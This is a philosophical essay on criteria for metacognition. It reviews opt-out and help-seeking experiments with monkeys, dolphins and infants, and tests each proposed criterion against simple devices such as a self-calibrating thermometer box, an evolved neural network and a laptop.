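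In a second experiment, Kornell's monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Macaques also look for missing information without long training. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports an experiment with 120 of them. Each monkey watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus made of one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to search in the right place. Those whose view was blocked tended to go first to a central position from which they could check both hiding places. Each monkey made only one decision, so it could not have learned the right response during the experiment, although it may already have had a habit of looking around for food it hadn't seen.

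### Infants who ask for help

Hampton's design also works with children who can't yet describe what they know. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes and closed a curtain in front of the boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. The infant then pointed to a box, and the experimenter pushed it forward. On "impossible" trials, the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could only guess. Half of the infants first learned that they could ask their parent for help instead of pointing.

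When infants in the help group did point, they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. The difference came from the infants who asked for help at least once but not on every trial, who were right 72 per cent of the time. The 14 of the 40 infants in the help group who never asked were right 56 per cent of the time. Among the 21 infants who asked often enough for the comparison, requests were more common on impossible trials and became more common as the delay grew.

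Goupil and colleagues considered whether having a parent to turn to simply made the infants more motivated. They reasoned that greater motivation would produce more correct answers, whereas monitoring would produce fewer errors. The help group made fewer errors and gave about as many correct answers as the other group.

This suggests that asking for help replaced errors, but doesn't quite rule out an effect of motivation. An infant who has forgotten which of the two boxes holds the toy will guess right half the time, so if infants had asked for help only when they would have been guessing, correct answers would have fallen as much as errors. Both did fall on the impossible trials. On the trials where infants had seen the toy go into a box, errors fell but correct answers did not fall significantly. So either some errors came from faint or mistaken memories that the infants could tell were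 unreliable, or having a parent involved also helped them concentrate.

The infants probably hadn't learned during the experiment which trials to avoid. They had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they didn't ask for help more often as the session went on. Infants might instead turn to a parent whenever no answer comes to mind. Fifteen infants in the group without the help option did sometimes look at their parent before answering, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones.

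The 14 infants who never asked may have been confident, or they may not have understood that they could ask. They had somewhat smaller vocabularies than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments also suggest that infants monitor themselves. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Goupil and Kouider adapted a method from research on rats, which wait longer for a reward after a correct choice than after an error. They had 18-month-olds look for a hidden toy after a delay. Gweon and Schulz gave 16-month-olds an object that failed to work, and the infants asked for help more often when they were more likely to be the cause. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds who were unsure what an adult was referring to looked to the person best able to tell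 them.

Infants presumably do this outside the laboratory as well. *Growing Communicators* (2026) reports that toddlers sought information or help from their caregivers in just over 8 per cent of observed interactions, or about five times an hour. However, a child can ask for help because a situation is confusing without being aware that she is confused, so these findings are less informative than the experiment with the boxes.

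Older children find it easier to act on their own ignorance than to describe it. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box and let them decide whether to tell another person what was in it. The children tended to take their own ignorance into account accurately when deciding, but they overestimated what they knew when the experimenters asked them directly.

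*Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes a version of the opt-out task for 17 children aged about four and a half. The children gave presents in 20 shades between blue and pink either to one of two cartoon mice or to a helper who passed each present to the right mouse. They used the helper most for the shades near the middle, where they made the most mistakes. They also used the helper for many easier shades, so they were less efficient than adults or monkeys usually are.

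### Adults who do not notice their errors

People who notice they have made a mistake usually take more care over the next response. Shea and colleagues cite evidence that people also slow down after errors they don't know they have made. They also mention a neurological patient whose behaviour changed with the difficulty of a task even though she had no conscious experience of mental effort. They conclude that much control happens outside the slow, conscious kind of thinking that draws on working memory, and that such control can use representations of one's own cognitive processes, such as how uncertain a decision is.

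The evidence here is weaker than for macaques. The evidence of adaptation to difficulty comes from a single patient. The claim that people did not notice their errors depends on their own reports, and someone who faintly suspected that she had made an error might well say that she hadn't.

Even if nobody noticed anything, the slowing could have more than one cause. The brain might compare the movement it intended with the one it made, which would be self-monitoring. Or two competing responses might both still be active and delay the next one, which would not require any monitoring. So it is reasonable to accept that adults adjust without awareness, but not to assume that the adjustment always uses an estimate of their own performance. When it doesn't, a criterion for metacognition can exclude it without being too restrictive.

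### Private signals and public cues

The adult case shows why it matters what a response depends on. A natural way to restrict the notion of metacognition is to require that the response depend on an internal signal and not on a feature of the stimulus.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes private from public mechanisms. A private mechanism uses privileged access to one's own mental state. If a colleague asks a psychologist whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she tries to recall it, and only she can tell how the attempt is going. A public mechanism uses information that is available to anyone. If a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes because she knows her subject and roughly what six-year-olds ask, and her friend could judge this about as well.

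Hampton defines metacognition broadly enough to cover both public and private mechanisms, but he recognises that many researchers are mainly interested in the private kind, which he calls introspection. Since animals can't report what they are relying on, he argues that researchers can establish a private mechanism only by eliminating the likely public ones.

The dolphin Natua had to distinguish a tone of 2,100 hertz from any lower one, and he used the third lever most for tones just below 2,100. It is hard to tell whether he was responding to a feeling of uncertainty, because there are at least three other explanations. He might have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. He might have noticed his own hesitation and learned to press the third lever whenever he hesitated. Or he might have pressed it because neither of the other levers attracted him strongly enough.

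Transfer to new stimuli tests whether an animal has learned to avoid particular stimuli. Hampton suggests changing the standard tone to 3,100 hertz and watching a dolphin's first trials. A dolphin that has learned to avoid certain tones will have to learn again which ones to avoid, whereas one that has learned to avoid tones it can't place should use the third lever correctly straight away.

Transfer to a new task does little to rule out hesitation as the animal's cue. Animals hesitate over hard choices in almost any task, so a habit of opting out after hesitating would transfer too. Kornell's monkeys carried their betting over from perception to memory, but they also took longer over answers that turned out wrong and those on which they bet little. An experimenter can exclude hesitation by making the animal decide whether to take the test before seeing it. This also prevents opting out and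 answering from competing as responses.

The table below gives Hampton's assessment of five experiments, with each column showing whether one alternative explanation could account for the animals' behaviour. In the tube experiment, macaques could bend down and look through opaque tubes to find food, and they did so more often when they hadn't seen where it went. In the list experiment, macaques saw four shapes and then had to judge whether a test shape had been among them.

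| Experiment | Features of the stimulus | The animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natua's tones | possible | possible | possible |
| Looking into tubes | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Lists of shapes | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Betting after the answer | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
| Deciding before the test | ruled out | unlikely | ruled out |

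The experiment with lists shows how an average result can mislead. Like people, the monkeys remembered shapes from the beginning and end of a list better than those from the middle, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. But two monkeys, Abel and Baker, declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. Abel found these trials difficult, so avoiding them made sense. Baker usually got them right, so he was turning down rewards he would probably have earned. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these trials. If he was, he may have been responding to his own slowness rather than to how well he remembered.

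Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation of his own 2001 result. He also concluded that public mechanisms could explain most of the other results. He has since become more confident, and Hampton (2019) writes that some of the metacognition found in monkeys appears to be based on introspection of private mental states. Shea and colleagues add that recordings from single neurons in monkeys and rats match the animals' opting out and betting more closely than the stimuli do.

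Some experimenters now investigate which internal signals the animals use. Brown, Basile and colleagues let macaques decline a memory test or look at the picture again, and varied one memory signal while holding another constant to see how much each mattered. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, reports a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain what the primates do. One reason is that some animals opt out appropriately even when rewards and penalties come only after a whole block of trials, which makes it hard to connect an outcome with a particular stimulus.

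Macaques probably meet a criterion that requires an internal signal, but so does the thermometer device. It calculates its probability of being right, so if its designer changes the threshold from 20 to 30 degrees, it immediately starts to decline between 29.25 and 30.75 degrees. A device with a fixed rule to light its lamp between 19.25 and 20.75 degrees would keep following that rule and fail the transfer test. Whether the thermometer device declines can also depend on how noisy its thermometers are, so nobody could use the temperature alone to predict when its lamp will light. Some artificial neural networks also pass Hampton's test.

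The criterion can also be too exclusive, depending on what "private" means. If it means only that the cause of the response is inside the system, then slowing after an unnoticed error qualifies, and so does the box. If it means that the subject has access to the state, as the psychologist does when she tries to recall Skinner's title, then slowing after an unnoticed error does not qualify. It is then hard to say whether macaques qualify, since a signal might control an animal's choices without the animal having access to it in that sense. Hampton says that introspection may not require consciousness, though the two are closely connected in humans.

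The line between private and public information is also less clear than the criterion requires. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* discusses wavering, in which an animal moves back and forth between options. The animal's feeling of its own movements is private, but anyone watching can see the movements.

The 2024 review also notes that humans may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, and questions whether researchers should automatically deny metacognition to animals that do the same. For example, a student who expects to forget a chapter because it is long is using an external cue. A strict version of the criterion would therefore exclude some ordinary judgements people make about their own minds.

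### Judging the trial and judging oneself

Perner's challenge is that a response might depend on an internal signal without the subject making a judgement about itself. The 2024 review presents this as a distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey that has forgotten a picture is in a state of ignorance, which might lead it to judge that the trial is difficult. It could then skip the test without thinking about what it knows.

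Before the monkeys in Hampton's 2001 experiment saw the four test pictures, they had to decide whether to take the memory test, so they couldn't have been judging that these particular pictures were hard to tell apart. If they judged that the test would be difficult, the judgement must have depended on how well they remembered. But a judgement can depend on a state without being about it, as when someone judges that a room is hot because they feel hot.

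The review offers two further pieces of evidence in reply to Perner. In several studies, macaques with impairments to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, could know the answer in a memory or perception task and yet behave as if they didn't when judging their own performance. Macaques, like people, are also prone to "metacognitive illusions", in which they over- or underestimate their performance because of indirect cues, such as how similar the test items are. The review takes these results to support procedural metacognition, a form of self-evaluation that works through feelings and does not require concepts of mind.

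The results are good evidence that a separate process estimates how the animal will do, and that this process can go wrong while the memory is fine. Opting out is therefore not just what happens when a memory is too weak to produce an answer. But Perner could accept this and say that the process estimates how difficult the trial is. The illusions make this reading easier to defend, because similarity between pictures is a property of the pictures.

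Perner's challenge applies to human subjects as well. The infant who turns to her parent might be thinking "where is the toy?" and not "I don't know where the toy is". An adult who opts out of a hard trial might be thinking only about the trial. Unlike the infant, she can also say that she has forgotten, which shows that she can think about her own memory, but not that she was doing so when she opted out. So the challenge is a reason to doubt that opting out alone could ever show that a subject is thinking about its own mind, but not a reason to think that monkeys opt out in a different way from people.

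### Risk, and the capuchins that began to opt out

According to the 2024 review, the philosophers Peter Carruthers and David Williams hold that animals may opt out because they assess the risk of answering, without being aware of their own uncertainty. An animal that lacks information may also feel curious and look for it, and one that faces a doubtful choice may feel anxious and avoid it. In both cases the animal reacts to the feeling without recognising that it lacks knowledge. These assessments and feelings are first-order in the sense that they concern food, penalties and what to do next.

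Macaques readily opt out of hard trials, but capuchins had seemed unable to. Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, tested six capuchins and found that they treated an "uncertain" response differently from a "middle" response. This difference is a problem for the idea that opting out is just a third category that animals learn for stimuli in the middle of a range. But the capuchins rarely used the uncertainty response, even when mistakes brought very long delays, which made them look less metacognitive than macaques.

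Monkeys risked little by guessing in these tasks, however, because with two options a guess would be right half the time. In *Closing the Gap in Uncertainty Monitoring*, Beran, Perdue and Smith had macaques and capuchins search for the largest of six items on a screen, so a guess would succeed only one time in six. The capuchins now opted out of difficult trials too, though less often than the macaques. In a later experiment that varied the number of options, capuchins opted out more when there were six than when there were two.

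The obvious interpretation is that capuchins tolerate more risk than macaques. The capuchins opted out more when guessing became a worse bet, as Carruthers and Williams would predict. The result also makes a failure to opt out weaker evidence that an animal lacks metacognition, since the capuchins may have been sensitive to their uncertainty all along and found a 50 per cent chance acceptable. According to the 2024 review, it is still unclear whether they are metacognitive.

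The behaviour of great apes also fits the risk account. When looking into a tube takes more effort, apes look less often if they already know where the food is, but still look often if they don't. One study found that apes checked more often when a better reward was at stake, even if they had already seen it go into the tube. This counts against the idea that they look only when no other response comes to mind, since a better reward should make them more eager to choose at once. It makes sense if they are weighing the effort of checking against what they would lose by choosing wrongly. But they might also have looked more because they enjoyed seeing the better food.

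Some researchers have tried to show that opting out is more flexible than critics suppose. Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014), in *Cashing Out*, argue that most tasks keep risks and rewards constant, which may encourage animals to develop rigid habits. They compare how flexibly macaques and humans make uncertainty responses. Flexibility would be good evidence against the view that the animals have merely learned to associate certain stimuli with poor rewards. It would be much weaker evidence against Carruthers and Williams's view, since an animal that assesses risk should also adjust when the risks change.

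A better reply is that the risk is not visible on the screen. Two of Hampton's trials could have the same delay and rewards, yet one would be riskier because the monkey had forgotten the picture. To assess the risk, the monkey needs some internal signal that varies with how well it remembers. The risk account is therefore compatible with Hampton's claim that the response depends on an internal signal, but on that account the monkey does not represent the signal as a fact about its own memory.

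The thermometer device works in the same way. It uses information about its own reliability, but its decision concerns only the expected score. If Carruthers and Williams are right, a macaque that turns down a memory test may be doing the same kind of thing. A criterion that excludes the device because it merely weighs risks would then have to exclude the macaque's choice too, unless some other fact about the macaque distinguishes the two.

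## Representing one's own cognitive states without concepts of mind

Macaques and infants probably rely on an internal signal when they turn down a test or ask for help, but so does the thermometer device. Whether relying on such a signal is metacognitive may depend on what the signal represents. The device would not be metacognitive if its signal represented the room, but it might be if the signal represented its own processing, even if the device had no concept of processing.

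One such criterion comes from Shea and colleagues, who define metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. The subject need not be conscious of the representation or have any idea what a cognitive process is. In their main example, a group of neurons in the visual cortex responds to a line, and the neurons' average firing rate represents its length. The neurons never fire at exactly the same rate, and the more their rates differ, the less reliable the average is, so the spread of the rates carries information about the reliability of the percept. If the brain uses this information to control how much the percept influences other processes, Shea and colleagues count the spread as a metacognitive representation. If nothing in the brain used the information, the spread would carry it without representing it, just as the rings inside a living tree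 carry information about past weather.

Shea and colleagues' definition excludes control over one's own thinking that is guided only by goals and values. A woman who concentrates on her tax return because it is due tomorrow is controlling her attention, but she is guided by a thought about a deadline. The definition does include a process that detects that two incompatible actions are active at once and chooses between them, because that conflict is inside the system.

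This criterion easily satisfies premise 2. It requires neither language nor consciousness, so it doesn't rule out infants or animals from the start. It also includes adults who slow down after errors they haven't noticed, as long as the slowing comes from a signal about the error. The question is whether it also includes simple devices.

### A box that measures its own thermometers

The designer of the original box typed in the error variances of its thermometers. Suppose the box instead stores the last five readings of each thermometer and calculates the variances itself. In a steady room, thermometer A reads 21, 19, 19, 21 and 20. The average is 20, and the squared differences from it are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Dividing their sum by four (one less than the number of readings, the usual correction for a small sample) gives a variance of 1. Thermometer B reads 25, 21, 25, 21 and 23, which gives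 a variance of 4. Both variances match those the designer typed in. From the latest readings, 20 and 23, the box again calculates a 75 per cent chance that the room is warmer than 20 degrees, and it passes.

Then a wire in A works loose, and its readings become 22, 18, 18, 22 and 20. The latest reading is still 20, but A's variance is now 4, the same as B's. The box therefore gives the two thermometers equal weight:

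- estimate: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 23 = 21.5
- variance of the estimate: 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2

Twenty degrees is now 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the room is warmer is about 86 per cent. The box answers "yes, warmer". The latest readings are the same as before, and the box behaves differently only because it has a different figure for A's reliability. (It may seem odd that a fault makes the box readier to answer. A's reading of exactly 20 had been holding the estimate close to the threshold, and the box now gives that reading less weight.)

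A sceptic could say that the scatter is information about the room, since A's readings also vary when the temperature does. But the box can separate these causes, because a change in the room moves both thermometers together, while their errors are independent. If T is the temperature and e_A is A's error, then:

- Var(A) = Var(T) + Var(e_A)
- Cov(A, B) = Var(T)
- so Var(e_A) = Var(A) − Cov(A, B)

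The covariance measures how much the two sets of readings vary together, which is the variation due to the room. The rest of A's variation is A's own error. Five readings are too few for this to work well, but a few hundred would be enough, and a very cheap chip could do the arithmetic.

The figure for A can also be wrong. If A's last five readings happen to be close together, the box will overrate A. This supports calling the figure a representation, because many philosophers think a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it.

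So the box seems to meet the definition. Reading a thermometer is probably not a cognitive process, and that is enough to exclude the box, but the requirement that a system represent its own processes then plays no part in excluding it. Any creature that has cognition and weights its senses by their reliability would still qualify, and feeling for a light switch in the dark would again be metacognition.

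Another objection is that the figure represents A's reliability only because an engineer gave it that function, just as the marks on a ruler represent centimetres only because people use them that way. An animal's states are different, on this view, because they get their functions from evolution or learning. But selection can also give functions to very simple systems.

### A network that evolved to check its memory

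In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) evolved small artificial neural networks that could pass a version of Hampton's memory test. Each trial began with one of five patterns, each a row of five digits with a single 1, such as 00100. During a delay of varying length, the network received only 00000. It then had to take the test on a third of trials, while on the rest it could decline and earn 0.3 points.

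In the test, the network received the five patterns in random order, and the first one it responded to strongly enough counted as its answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or no answer earned nothing. Guessing therefore earned 0.2 points on average, so a network that had forgotten the pattern did better by declining. On some trials there was no pattern to remember, and only declining earned a reward.

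While the network was choosing, the five digit inputs each received the same number, 0.25. So nothing in the input indicated which pattern the network had seen or whether it still remembered that pattern.

Each network had seven input neurons and at most 16 others. Some of these were modulatory neurons, which change how fast other connections learn. Yamato and colleagues ran the evolutionary process ten times, for 1,000 generations each time. In their earlier experiments, networks had evolved that passed the test in less interesting ways. Some declined whenever the pattern was a hard one, whatever the state of their memory, and others reacted to a disturbance in the network without consulting the stored pattern. To separate such cases, the researchers use three criteria, each of which includes the one before:

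- C1: the network passes the behavioural test, and not mainly by reacting to particular patterns.
- C2: it does so by consulting some of its stored information about the pattern.
- C3: its decision depends mainly on a second-order representation that it has constructed itself, which means that it stores information about the state of its memory.

They judged that one of the ten runs produced networks that met C3. After a delay of 40 steps, the network they analysed was right on 34 to 36 per cent of the tests it had to take, depending on the pattern, and on 76 to 84 per cent of those it chose to take. It declined about three-quarters of the tests, and would have been right on 18 to 22 per cent of those, about the rate expected from guessing.

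Choosing which tests to take raised the network's average score. When the pattern was 00001, the network took 27 per cent of the tests and got 83.5 per cent of those right, so its average score was 0.27 × 0.835 + 0.73 × 0.3, or about 0.44. It would have scored about 0.36 by taking every test and 0.3 by declining every test.

The network stores the pattern in the connections between the five digit inputs and one modulatory neuron, with a positive or negative connection for each digit. Two other modulatory neurons protect these connections during the delay. Noise gradually breaks down the protection, and the connections drift towards their most negative value. When the network has to choose, the five digit inputs are equal, and the total input the modulatory neuron receives through these connections is positive if the memory is intact and negative if it has decayed. If the total is negative,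 the modulatory neuron alters the connections to the neuron that controls declining, which makes the network decline.

This is a check on the network's own memory, so the network meets C2. It arguably also meets C3, because the altered connections store the result of the check, and Yamato and colleagues take these connections to represent whether the network remembers. They compare it with a network in which the result drives the decision directly, without first changing any connections. This second network could behave like the evolved one, but on their view it meets only C2 because it never forms a second-order representation.

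If they are right, a system with at most 16 neurons beyond its inputs can meet even the narrowest criterion they consider. Only one run in ten produced such a network, but that rate reflects how often this kind of search finds the mechanism, not how complex the mechanism has to be, and an engineer could copy the network without repeating the search.

However, the verdict on C3 depends on interpretation. The evolved network and its look-alike differ in whether the result of the check is stored before it affects the decision. If storage is what matters, the extended thermometer device qualifies, since it could hardly work without storing its figures. It is also unclear which part of the network is the representation. When Yamato and colleagues compare the network to Nelson and Narens's scheme, they identify the meta-level's model with the state of the modulatory neuron, not with the connections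 it alters. But the look-alike must also contain something whose state depends on the check, so it seems to have a model too.

A sceptic could also say that the altered connections are just one step in the chain of causes between a decayed memory and a declined test. Yamato and colleagues can inspect every connection in the network, which nobody can do with a monkey, but the sceptic could accept all their findings and still hold this view. So more detailed recordings from monkeys may not settle whether monkeys represent their own memories either.

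C3 may even be too exclusive. People seem to judge their memories from cues such as familiarity rather than directly from the memory's strength, so Yamato and colleagues are certain only that human metamemory meets C2.

### Being above a process and being about it

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that some psychologists call a process metacognitive merely because it is above others in a hierarchy of control. In research on humans, they say, a metacognitive process must also be about the process it controls. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody thinks attention is a form of metacognition. Monitoring doesn't make a process metacognitive either. Part of the attention system keeps track of things a person isn't attending to and assesses their relevance, which may be how people notice their own name in a conversation across the room. This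 part monitors what the person's perceptions represent, such as the name, and not the fact that they are perceptions.

Carruthers and Williams do not think metacognition requires concepts of mental states. They allow that someone might detect a state of her own mind in the way that people can see a shade of colour for which they have no concept. She might also think about a mental state without knowing what it is, just as a walker who sees a shadow in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without recognising it as one. In both cases, they require only that she represent the mental state.

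The extended thermometer device meets this requirement quite well. Its 75 per cent probability that the room is warmer than 20 degrees is about the room, but its figure for A's error variance is about A and would be the same in a cold room and a warm one. Shea and colleagues' example is less clear, because the brain may have no separate state that represents the spread of firing. When firing is more spread out, the neurons may simply have less effect on what happens next. So the device may meet the requirement better than a human brain does when it weights a percept.

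In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers explains how an animal such as a monkey could pass a memory test without representing its memory. A person might say that she took the test whenever she could recall what had been on the screen. But she and the monkey could both be following a rule about the screen, "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever their memory image shows. Without an image, the rule gives the subject no reason to take the test, so the subject declines.

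This works well when the memory is either clear or absent, but faint memories are harder to account for. Carruthers says that the animal should take the test if the image is vivid enough, and vividness is a property of the image, not of the screen. He could reply that a process can be sensitive to vividness without representing it, just as a lock is sensitive to the shape of a key. That seems right, but Shea and colleagues are then likely to ask why using information about vividness isn't enough to count as representing it. The disagreement about monkeys is partly about what representation is, which opt-out experiments can't resolve.

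Greely (2023), in *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, defines metacognition broadly, as any representation of a representation, and argues that it is common among animals. His main example is reality testing, the ability to tell one's own perceptions from imagination and memory. A creature that confused remembered food with food in front of it would not survive for long, and Greely argues that rats and mice can tell the difference although they have no concepts of mental states. He suggests that they can tell from how an experience changes when they move, since an afterimage, for example, follows a person's gaze while a table stays where it is.

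A simple robot could use much the same method. To find out whether a dark spot in its camera image is an object or a smudge on the lens, it can turn the camera and see whether the spot stays in the same place in the image. The same check would work for a memory, such as a stored image that the robot was replaying. Greely could say that the robot merely treats two kinds of image differently without representing them as images, but then someone could say the same about the rat.

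### Feelings without metarepresentation

Proust thinks that procedural metacognition, which works through feelings such as the feeling of knowing a name one can't recall, does not involve metarepresentation. According to Proust (2019), developmental, comparative and neuroscientific research shows that agents can pursue informational goals and monitor their progress without representing their mental states as mental states. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example of the kind of simple rule involved: "if it cannot be remembered easily, then seek more information".

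Proust, in *How does metacognition work?*, distinguishes a mental state's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the activity that carries the content. Proust argues that feelings such as the feeling of knowing come from the vehicle. On this view, the activity of searching for a name contains clues about whether the search will succeed, and the brain uses these clues without inspecting the name, much as someone can tell from the crackle that a phone line is bad without following the conversation. People can have a strong feeling of knowing because of partial information that turns out to be wrong, which would be surprising if they were inspecting the memory directly. Recordings from rats making perceptual decisions also suggest that the brain predicts success from how quickly neural activity begins and how intense and coherent it is.

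Langland-Hassan objects to this using Proust's own model of the mechanism. In this model, one process gathers evidence for each of two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Another process raises or lowers the threshold according to past successes and failures. The model describes a computation that a system not made of neurons could also carry out, so Langland-Hassan thinks it is a mistake to say that the process that adjusts the threshold represents neural properties.

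Proust could reply that speed and coherence are properties of the processing, whatever it runs on. That would answer the objection, but it would also allow machines to have procedural metacognition. The process that adjusts the threshold is not much more complicated than the box with an error counter.

Langland-Hassan also thinks the adjustment need not be about the subject. The process could be working out how difficult a question can be before it is no longer worth answering, in which case it is about the questions.

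Proust considers whether her account includes too much. She accepts that squinting, an example raised by a commenter, shows metacognitive monitoring, since someone who squints at a distant sign is trying to see better. She then considers whether the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light must also count. She answers that metacognition depends on the function of a process and not on the structure of its control. The reflex doesn't count because its goal is to protect the eye rather than to obtain information.

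This answer may not work even for the pupil, since a narrower pupil also sharpens the image. In any case, it doesn't exclude the thermometer device, whose only purpose is to provide information. The device weights its thermometers and withholds doubtful answers because its designer wanted the answers it gives to be right.

Whether the appeal to feelings excludes the device depends on what a feeling is. If procedural metacognition requires a conscious feeling, the device doesn't have it, but neither does a typist who corrects a slip without noticing, and it would be very hard to establish that a macaque does. If a feeling is just a signal that predicts success and guides action, the macaque and the typist may have it, but so does the device. Proust accepts that unconscious mechanisms control some cognitive actions, much as expert typists correct their errors unconsciously, and says that she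 is still trying to explain why feelings of this kind are sometimes conscious. This suggests that she wouldn't make consciousness a requirement for metacognition in general.

### Swatting flies

Langland-Hassan worries that swatting a fly would count as metacognitive because it involves predicting and comparing. When someone swings at a fly, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and look, compares the prediction with what happens, and corrects the swing. The mismatch could be information about the hand (that it is too far to the left) or about the prediction (that it was wrong).

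Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a signal involved in learning represents something about another representation. Suppose an animal expects four drops of juice for pressing a lever and receives six. The prediction error is 6 − 4 = 2. If the animal learns by adding half of the error to its estimate, it will expect 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 drops next time. On Shea's view, the error signal represents how far the estimate, itself a representation, was from the reward.

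*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* notes that the learning system Shea has in mind is very simple. It does not represent what causes what. It has only a single estimate of the expected reward for each behaviour, and the error signal indicates how inaccurate that estimate is. An engineer could build it with one stored number, a subtraction and a multiplication.

One could also take the signal to be about the juice, since there were two more drops than usual. Or one could say that it represents nothing and simply pushes the estimate up. Shea's interpretation has the advantage of fitting what the signal does, which is to change the estimate. But if it is right, it is hard to see why the error in a swing at a fly should be any different, and a person swatting flies is representing his own representations all the time.

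Shea and colleagues would probably not object. They list prediction errors as a central source of metacognitive representations, and they don't claim that every creature with such representations is aware of itself.

Langland-Hassan, by contrast, tries to keep a link between the animal experiments and self-knowledge. Some philosophers think that people find out what they believe by considering the world. Someone who asks herself whether it is raining, and answers yes, concludes that she believes it is raining. This method doesn't explain how she could discover that she has no opinion, because no fact about the weather would show it. Langland-Hassan suggests the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". An animal that opts out of difficult trials already has the first half of this rule but lacks the concept it would need to draw the conclusion.

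On this proposal, opting out is only a component of metacognition about one's own mind. This makes the experiments relevant without implying that monkeys are self-aware, so the proposal excludes one of the cases that premise 2 requires a criterion to include. The thermometer device has the same component, since it also detects when a question is difficult for it.

Some evidence also suggests that the component is not shared in the way Langland-Hassan proposes. Carruthers and Williams describe an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues in which adults did an opt-out task like those used with monkeys and also rated their confidence in words. The correlation between performance on the two tasks was close to zero. If confidence reports depended on the ability to opt out, people who were better at one should tend to be better at the other. However, correlations can also be low when tasks measure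 individual differences poorly. Carruthers and Williams also accept that opting out might involve a separate, implicit form of metacognition.

### Curiosity and mental effort

Carruthers and Williams have since looked for better examples of metacognition without concepts. They distinguish model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simple model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents one's own mental states or processes without such a model. (Shea's reward-learning system is "model-free" in the different sense that it lacks a model of causes in the world.) They deny that tests like the opt-out task provide evidence of even simple model-based metacognition in animals, but they defend two kinds of model-free metacognition, one involving curiosity and the other mental effort.

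In 2019, Carruthers and Williams treated curiosity as entirely first-order, an emotion-like state with a question as its content. When someone is curious about her new neighbours, the question is what they are like, which is about the neighbours and not about her ignorance of them. On the later view, curiosity also involves a representation with the content *unknown*, and so does a failed memory search. A monkey that tries and fails to remember where the food is would then be representing a fact about itself, although a very thin one.

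*Unknown* might be about the monkey, since something can be unknown only to someone. But Perner could treat it like difficulty, as a property that the monkey attributes to the location of the food. Either way, a state like this is easy to build. The thermometer device could keep a log of past temperatures, get "no entry" when it searches for a missing one, and then take a new reading. It would have a state that means something close to "unknown" and leads it to seek information. It wouldn't have the emotion, but if the emotion is what separates the monkey from the device, then the difference isn't that the monkey represents its own states.

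Mental effort is a stronger candidate. People and many other animals decide whether a demanding task is worth the effort. On the model-free account, they do this by evaluating a signal that represents how heavily they are using executive resources, such as working memory and controlled attention. The signal is a rough magnitude, more like a sense of loudness than a thought, and an animal can have it without any concept of attention or memory.

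The mental effort signal is harder to interpret as information about the world than the others. The same sum takes more effort when someone is tired, although the sum hasn't changed. Saying that the signal represents how difficult the sum is at the moment seems to be a roundabout way of describing the person doing it. The account also covers many of the cases in premise 2, because many animals weigh mental effort and the signal may not have to be conscious. The patient Shea and colleagues mention adapted to the difficulty of a task without feeling any effort.

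But a laptop can do something similar by measuring how busy its processor is and postponing a backup until the load falls. The measurement is about the laptop's own processing, it is a simple magnitude, and it controls what the laptop does next. So the signal that is perhaps most clearly about the system's own processing is also one of the easiest to build.

A defender of the account can say that a processor isn't an executive resource. But a processor can run almost any program, so it isn't enough to define executive resources as general-purpose. They would have to be resources for a particular kind of thinking, such as forming beliefs and making decisions. This would exclude the laptop and keep the monkey, but because of the larger system and not because of the signal, as in Michel and Lau's reply about consciousness. It would also exclude much implicit self-monitoring, since a typist who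 corrects a slip without noticing it probably isn't weighing up how hard she is thinking.

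## Thinking of one's own mind in mental-state concepts

A laptop can measure how busy its processor is without having any notion of thinking. The most direct way to exclude it, along with the thermometer device, is to demand that notion. According to Langland-Hassan, Perner and Carruthers both hold that a creature is metacognitive only if it has thoughts about its own mind that use concepts of mental states, such as "know", "believe" or "uncertain". (Carruthers has since allowed, with Williams, that someone could represent her own mental states without such concepts, but he still thinks that people's explicit judgements of confidence depend on them.)

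The thermometer device clearly fails this strict criterion. Its figure for thermometer A's error variance may represent something about A, but the device can't think of it as uncertainty. That would involve understanding, at least roughly, that uncertainty is a state someone can be in about a question, that it isn't the same as being wrong, and that more evidence might end it. The device has only a number and a rule for using it. Adding an error counter or a model of its own averaging unit would give it more numbers and rules, but not this understanding.

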